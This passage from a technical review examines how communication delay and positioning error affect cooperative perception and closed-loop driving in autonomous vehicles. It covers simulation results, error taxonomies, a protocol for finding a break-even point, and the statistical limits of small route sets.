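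A joint test of delay and positioning error would ideally use radio and positioning logs from the same drive. If only separate logs exist, a tester could sort them into open and blocked streets and draw both faults from the same type of street. The tester could then compare the results with two extreme cases, one where the faults occur independently and one where they always occur together.

### A protocol for finding the break-even point

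A test on recorded data could support a claim that cooperation helps if it followed these steps.

1. Train the same detector with and without collaborators, using the same recordings and training effort. Score both versions on the same objects, leaving out the collaborators themselves. Add the best available single-vehicle detector as a second baseline, since a manufacturer could install that instead of a radio.
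2. Replay measured throughput and packet loss, and calculate each message's delay from its size. Include computing time and the wait for the next fusion cycle. Use traces from drives that played no part in training.
3. Apply the positioning errors from the same place and time as the radio trace. Run each fault separately as well, to show how much of the loss comes from their combination. Report any errors already in the recorded poses and timestamps.
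4. Report results by object speed, distance and visibility. Wan and colleagues describe a measure that suits the last of these, the recall of objects that only a collaborator can see, but only four of the studies they reviewed used custom measures of this kind. Recall ignores false detections, so the report should count ghost objects too.
5. Multiply all delays and pose errors by a factor k, and find the value at which the cooperative score equals the baseline. Estimate its uncertainty by resampling whole scenes, because neighbouring frames show almost the same traffic. CooperScene has only 24 scenes, of which about seven would be available for testing if the researchers' split follows scenes.

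The value of k at which cooperation stops helping measures the safety margin. Suppose a trace has an average message age of 150 milliseconds and a typical position error of 0.4 metres. A break-even k of 1.3 means the vehicle can tolerate 195 milliseconds and 0.52 metres together. If the break-even k is 0.7, the vehicle would already do better without its collaborators under the conditions measured on that drive. Break-even values can differ between hidden pedestrians and visible cars, so a single average should not replace the separate results.

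## Driving simulations with delay and position errors

Average precision (AP) counts every object equally. If a shared message shifts the estimated position of a parked car half a metre away from the road, AP falls even though the ego vehicle can drive past as before. AP barely changes when a message makes the vehicle miss one pedestrian among thousands of objects, but the vehicle may hit that pedestrian. AP also doesn't depend on when misses occur. If a detector finds a pedestrian in 80 of 100 frames, its recall is the same whether the 20 misses come just before the vehicle has to brake or after it has stopped.

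Cooperation can improve detection scores while increasing collisions, or do the reverse. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Collaborative Autonomous Driving*, tested fusion methods on V2Xverse, a driving simulation they built for connected vehicles. One method, V2X-ViT, raised AP@0.7 for vehicles from 0.73 to 0.84 compared with the ego vehicle alone, but collisions with vehicles also rose, from 1.71 to 4.05 per kilometre. For pedestrians, AP@0.5 fell from 0.24 to 0.12, yet collisions fell slightly, from 2.99 to 2.61 per kilometre. Speed may explain part of this, since the vehicle drove about 20% faster with V2X-ViT.

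### How detections steer the simulated vehicle

V2Xverse runs closed-loop tests in the CARLA simulator. At each step, the ego vehicle fuses a roadside unit's data with its own and detects the objects around it. A planning network uses the last second of detections and features to plan the vehicle's next ten positions, and a controller turns the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. CARLA then moves the vehicle and generates new sensor data from its new position. If a late message delays braking for a pedestrian, the vehicle is closer to the pedestrian in every later frame than it would have been without the delay.

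The standard test has 67 routes in one simulated town, averaging 412 metres. Liu and colleagues turned off the traffic lights, made some pedestrians ignore traffic and added hazards such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. The simulation places a roadside unit 12 metres ahead of the ego vehicle, on the right-hand side, and moves it along every five seconds. This gives the vehicle a well-placed collaborator for the whole route, which no real road does.

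The driving score for a route is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each collision:

driving score = completion × 0.50^(pedestrians hit) × 0.60^(vehicles hit) × 0.65^(fixed objects hit)

Other violations, such as driving too slowly, each multiply the score by 0.7. A vehicle scores 50 if it finishes the route but hits one pedestrian, or if it stops halfway without hitting anything. Collision rates can also mislead when a vehicle completes little of its route. COOPERNAUT had one of the lowest pedestrian collision rates in the comparison, 1.02 per kilometre, but completed only 12% of the route on average.

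These collision rates are a poor guide to those on real roads. Even an expert controller with access to the simulation's true state hit 1.40 pedestrians per kilometre. The way simulated pedestrians behave may be part of the reason. In *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026), CARLA's standard pedestrians were involved in collisions in 23.3% of 2,000 runs. A model closer to human behaviour reduced this to 7.5%, still above the real-world rate. Simulated rates are therefore useful mainly for comparing methods in the same traffic.

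### Errors that cooperation causes or fails to correct

Guo and colleagues used V2Xverse to study how perception errors lead to collisions. They compared the cooperative result with what the ego vehicle detected alone, and called an error "misleading" if the vehicle's own detection was right and "miscorrected" if it was already wrong. Each group has three types of error.

| Error in the cooperative result | Ego vehicle alone was right | Ego vehicle alone was wrong |
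|---|---|---|
| No box overlaps a real object | Misleading miss | Miscorrected miss |
| A box overlaps a real object with an IoU of at most 0.5 | Misleading misplacement | Miscorrected misplacement |
| A box overlaps no real object | Misleading false detection | Miscorrected false detection |

At the junction, a miscorrected miss occurs if the roadside unit's data do not add the pedestrian behind the building. A misleading misplacement occurs if the vehicle correctly detects a car ahead but cooperation moves its bounding box too far. A misleading false detection is a ghost object where the vehicle alone detected nothing.

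The definitions have two weaknesses. Miscorrected misses include objects that no collaborator could see, so they do not always mean that cooperation went wrong. The formula for a misplacement requires only that some cooperative box partly overlaps the object, so a car still counts as misplaced if one box fits it well and a duplicate overlaps its edge.

### Four fusion methods with faults added

Guo and colleagues began with 32 routes and kept only those that the vehicle drove without a violation when it had perfect perception. A violation was a collision, leaving the road or failing to finish. Failures on the routes they kept should therefore come from perception rather than the planner.

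The researchers tested early fusion, late fusion, F-Cooper and V2X-ViT, with a roadside unit as the collaborator, and compared them with a single vehicle. In the delay test, the roadside unit's data were 500 to 1,000 milliseconds old, a range that includes the 893 milliseconds CoSDH's data took in CooperScene. All four methods had the same range of delays, although early fusion's raw points would take far longer to send than late fusion's boxes. In the pose test, they shifted the roadside unit's pose by up to 0.6 metres on each axis and rotated it by up to 0.6 degrees.

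The table gives the average driving score and the share of routes with a collision.

| What the ego vehicle uses | Score, no fault | Score, delay | Score, pose error | Collisions, no fault | Collisions, delay | Collisions, pose error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own sensors only | 69.1 | 69.1 | 69.1 | 36.8% | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| Raw points (early fusion) | 77.1 | 72.9 | 64.2 | 26.3% | 31.6% | 42.1% |
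| Boxes (late fusion) | 78.9 | 71.2 | 74.3 | 26.3% | 36.8% | 31.6% |
| F-Cooper | 75.9 | 71.2 | 62.5 | 31.6% | 31.6% | 42.1% |
| V2X-ViT | 81.0 | 65.1 | 77.2 | 26.3% | 42.1% | 26.3% |

Without faults, all four methods score higher than the single vehicle. Either fault removes nearly all of the average benefit, lowering the four methods' mean score from 78.2 to about 70, a point or less above the single vehicle's 69.1.

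Delay harms V2X-ViT most, even though its fusion network takes the message age as an input. The delays were longer than the 400 milliseconds its developers had tested. Pose error harms early fusion and F-Cooper most and makes both perform worse than the single vehicle. Their average route completion also drops to about 70%, against 74.7% for the single vehicle.

Late fusion is the only method whose score stays above the single vehicle's under both faults, although it was the most fragile in many detection tests. This may be because a box half a metre out of place fails a strict IoU threshold but still marks an obstacle in the road for the planner.

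### Which errors come before a violation

Guo and colleagues counted the six error types in the last ten seconds of each run and used logistic regression to test which ones predict a violation. If p is the probability of a violation and nₖ is the number of errors of type k, the model is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ βₖ nₖ

The odds of a violation are p / (1 − p), and each extra error of type k multiplies them by e^βₖ, the odds ratio. The table lists the error types with a p-value below 0.05.

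| Condition | Error type | Odds ratio per error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | Miscorrected misplacement | 1.019 | 0.047 |
| Delay | Misleading misplacement | 1.137 | 0.024 |
| Delay | Miscorrected miss | 1.015 | 0.023 |
| Delay | Miscorrected false detection | 1.037 | 0.016 |
| Pose error | Misleading misplacement | 1.169 | 0.014 |

These ratios look small because each applies to a single error. Under pose error, V2X-ViT's runs with a violation averaged 14.7 misleading misplacements, and its runs without one averaged 4.0. In the statistical model, 10.7 extra errors multiply the odds of a violation by about 5.3.

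Misleading misplacements have the largest effect per error under both faults. In one collision the researchers examined, a pedestrian crossed from a hidden position. Without faults, the roadside unit's data let the vehicle stop in time. With a pose error, the vehicle misjudged the pedestrian's position and did not slow soon enough. The researchers classify this as a misleading misplacement, which by their definition means the vehicle's own sensors had located the pedestrian correctly by then. Keeping the vehicle's own detections as a separate output might have prevented the crash.

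Delay and pose error made misleading false detections much more common, but these detections did not predict violations. In runs without a violation, their average over the four methods rose from 13 to 34 under delay and to 26 under pose error. A falsely detected object usually makes a vehicle brake, and needless braking does not count as a violation unless the vehicle fails to finish.

The regression is weak evidence that any particular error type causes violations. It tested six types in three conditions, and about one of those 18 tests would give a p-value below 0.05 by chance. A standard correction divides the threshold by 18, to 0.003, and none of the five results meets it.

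Location may also confound the comparison. The last ten seconds before a crash often take place at a busy junction, whereas those of a successful run take place at the end of the route. A busy junction has more objects that the vehicle can mislocate or hit. The number of objects is probably not the whole explanation, because AP was also 15.4% lower in runs with violations.

### What 19 routes can show

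The collision rates suggest that only 19 of the 32 routes passed the filter. Rates of 26.3, 31.6, 36.8 and 42.1% correspond to 5, 6, 7 and 8 routes out of 19, and no other total up to 32 fits. This is an inference, because Guo and colleagues refer only to the original 32. If it is correct, the vehicle committed a violation on the other 13 routes even with perfect perception, and a collision on one of the 19 routes adds 5.3 percentage points to the collision rate.

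The single vehicle then had collisions on seven routes, while three of the cooperative methods had them on five. To find how many routes would distinguish these rates reliably, let p₁ = 0.263 and p₂ = 0.368. With separate routes for each condition, the number needed per condition is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)² ≈ 300

The value 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power, so four out of five such experiments would detect a real difference of this size.

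Fewer routes may be enough if both vehicles drive the same ones, as they did here. Only routes where their outcomes differ provide evidence. If cooperation prevents collisions on 10.5% of routes and never causes one, about 70 routes are enough. If it prevents collisions on 20.5% and causes them on 10%, the net benefit is the same but the test needs about 210 routes. If the two vehicles' outcomes on a route are unrelated, using the same routes does not help, and the test again needs about 300.

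With only 19 routes, none of the differences in collision rate can be statistically significant. The largest difference is three routes, as when V2X-ViT went from five routes with collisions to eight under delay. Even if the outcome changed on only those three routes, all three would change in the same direction by chance a quarter of the time. Significance would require at least six changes, all in the same direction.

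The driving score contains more information, but a few routes can still dominate it. In this study, route completion counts only up to the first violation. A vehicle that would have scored 100 on a route scores 25 if it hits a pedestrian halfway, which lowers the average over 19 routes by 3.9 points. Four such routes would account for V2X-ViT's entire loss under delay. The researchers repeated their experiments, but repeating the same routes does not add new traffic situations.

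### A larger test and a different ranking

The original tests by Liu and colleagues used all 67 routes, or about 28 kilometres of road. Their best method, CoDriving, saves bandwidth by having the ego vehicle request data near its planned path. The request for each cell is

R = exp(−d² / (2σ²))

where d is the distance to the nearest planned position and σ sets how quickly the request weakens with distance. The collaborator multiplies R by its confidence that the cell contains an object and sends the cells with the highest products. This favours objects already on the path over a pedestrian who is still several metres to the side but walking towards it.

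Without faults, CoDriving's driving score was 77.2, compared with 33.8 for the ego vehicle alone. The other methods ranked in almost the reverse of the order that Guo and colleagues found. Early fusion scored 59.1, late fusion 52.4, F-Cooper 44.0 and V2X-ViT 39.4, although V2X-ViT came first on the 19 routes. The filter removed hard routes, and the two teams may have trained the methods differently. Whatever the reason, a ranking from one set of simulated routes may not hold on another.

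Liu and colleagues then delayed the shared data by up to 600 milliseconds or added Gaussian pose noise of up to 0.6 metres and 0.6 degrees. At long delays, the other methods' driving scores fell to about the level of the ego vehicle driving alone, while CoDriving stayed above it. At the highest pose noise, CoDriving scored about 50, which was still 47% more than the vehicle alone, but the noise removed more than half of the benefit of cooperation.

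### Planned paths on recorded data

Running a planner in a simulator takes much longer than scoring its output on recordings, so some studies test faults only on recordings (open loop). The usual measure is average displacement error (ADE), the average distance between the planned positions and an expert driver's recorded positions.

ADE barely changes even when cooperation greatly improves driving. On V2Xverse, CoDriving lowered ADE by less than 2 centimetres, from 0.636 to 0.619 metres, while more than doubling the driving score. Most recorded frames show ordinary driving, where a vehicle plans almost the same path whether or not it can see a hidden pedestrian. If failing to brake puts the plan 3 metres off in one frame out of 100, the average rises by only 3 centimetres.

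*Defer to Plan* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps the vehicle's and the roadside unit's features separate until the planning stage, where a network sets the weight of each. Without faults, the system achieved a closed-loop driving score of 79.7, slightly above CoDriving's. The researchers tested its robustness to faults only on recordings.

| Fault | ADE, CoDriving (m) | ADE, *Defer to Plan* (m) |
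|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.599 |
| 200 ms delay | 0.620 | 0.599 |
| 400 ms delay | 0.626 | 0.600 |
| 600 ms delay | 0.635 | 0.613 |
| Pose noise of 0.6 | 0.652 | 0.623 |

A delay of 600 milliseconds increased the new system's ADE by 2.34%, or 1.4 centimetres. Li and colleagues conclude that the network learns to rely less on late roadside data. But a network that made little use of roadside data even when they arrived on time would give the same result. Li and colleagues do not report their system's ADE without the roadside unit, which would help to distinguish the two explanations.

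The CoDriving column shows that ADE can be a poor guide to driving performance. At the highest pose noise, CoDriving's ADE of 0.652 is worse than the 0.636 that Liu and colleagues measured for the ego vehicle alone, yet its closed-loop score is still 47% higher than that of the ego vehicle alone. The two ADE figures come from different papers, but the papers' fault-free ADEs for CoDriving differ by only a millimetre.

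ADE can also rise because cooperation finds more objects. In *Collaborative Trajectory Prediction via Late Fusion*, Abdel Madjid, Mebrahtu and colleagues (2026) predicted the paths of surrounding road users and calculated the displacement error only for those the vehicle had detected. In one simulated test, sharing predictions lowered the proportion of missed pedestrians from 21.0% to 19.4% but raised the average error from 0.354 to 0.357 metres, because the newly found pedestrians were harder to predict. The researchers therefore prefer a success rate, the proportion of all real objects whose final predicted position is within half a metre of the true one.

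In their method, each car broadcasts its predicted paths for nearby objects, and the receiver combines them with its own. The delay depends on message size:

delay in milliseconds = 0.0197 × bytes + X

where X is a random delay with a median of 23 milliseconds. A 1,000-byte message typically takes 43 milliseconds, and the model loses 10% of messages that large. The table shows the success rate on V2V4Real test recordings.

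| What the vehicle uses | First car | Second car |
|---|---|---|
| Its own predictions only | 24.88% | 37.78% |
| Shared predictions, no fault | 26.57% | 39.00% |
| Shared predictions, delay | 26.49% | 38.95% |
| Shared predictions, delay and packet loss | 26.47% | 38.91% |

The faults reduce an already small gain by only about 0.1 points. One reason is that each message contains timed predictions for the next two seconds, so the receiver can discard the part that has passed and use the rest. The faults are also mild, and the test adds no pose error. At a delay of 893 milliseconds, nearly half of each predicted path would be out of date on arrival.

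### Warnings, hazards and simulated networks

A closed-loop comparison is fair only if both vehicles meet the same hazard. In many simulations, a hidden pedestrian starts walking when the ego vehicle reaches a certain point. A vehicle that receives an early warning may stop before that point, so the pedestrian never appears and the test doesn't measure how well the vehicle responds.

*LANTERN* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by starting the hazard no later than two seconds after the warning, except while a red light or a queue holds up the vehicle. Each of its 120 hazard routes has a matching route without a hazard, to detect needless braking. The same driving model drives each hazard route with and without a text warning that gives the hazard's position. The warnings raised the model's average score from 34.6 to 75.5 on a scale of 0 to 100, where any serious failure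 scores zero.

The simulator creates those warnings from the true positions, so the result shows the value of a correct and timely warning. A tester could use the same design to study delay by holding back the warning while keeping the hazard's timing fixed. They could also use the routes without hazards to measure how often a ghost object makes the vehicle brake.

Another approach calculates whether a detection comes early enough to prevent a crash. *CarlaNCAP* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) recreates scenes from the European car safety programme Euro NCAP and records them with a vehicle and 12 roadside units. A crash counts as avoided if three consecutive detections of the pedestrian or cyclist leave enough time to brake at 7.72 metres per second squared. When a wall hid a cyclist, the vehicle alone would have prevented about 33% of crashes, while two of the roadside units would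 each have prevented all of them. When parked cars hid a pedestrian, the vehicle alone would have prevented 66%.

These figures assume a total of 25 milliseconds for communication and processing. With a delay closer to a second, a warning could still prevent a crash if the roadside unit had already been detecting the cyclist for several seconds, but not if it first detected a child as they ran into the road. The calculation includes no pose error, so it does not show whether a misplaced detection would still trigger braking.

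The choice of scenes also affects the average benefit. *Roadside-Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2026) deliberately includes more junctions with blocked views and more unpredictable pedestrians than a driver would ordinarily encounter. This is a sensible way to find failures, but an average over these routes overstates how much cooperation helps on a typical drive.

Few of these studies simulate a radio network, and even a network simulator does not guarantee realistic message loss. *ITS Fairy* (2026) links simulated traffic with a network simulator and compares assisted vehicles with unassisted ones in 100 encounters per setting. To test robustness, it drops messages at random just before the vehicle would use them, which, according to the paper, does not represent correlated radio loss. The simulated buildings also block the vehicles' sensors but not the radio link to the roadside, although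 real buildings can block both.

*OpenCAMS* (2025) provides the software for a more realistic test. It connects CARLA with the traffic simulator SUMO and the network simulator OMNeT++, so message delays and losses can depend on where the vehicles are and how many are transmitting. A tester would still have to add satellite positioning errors that match the simulated streets.
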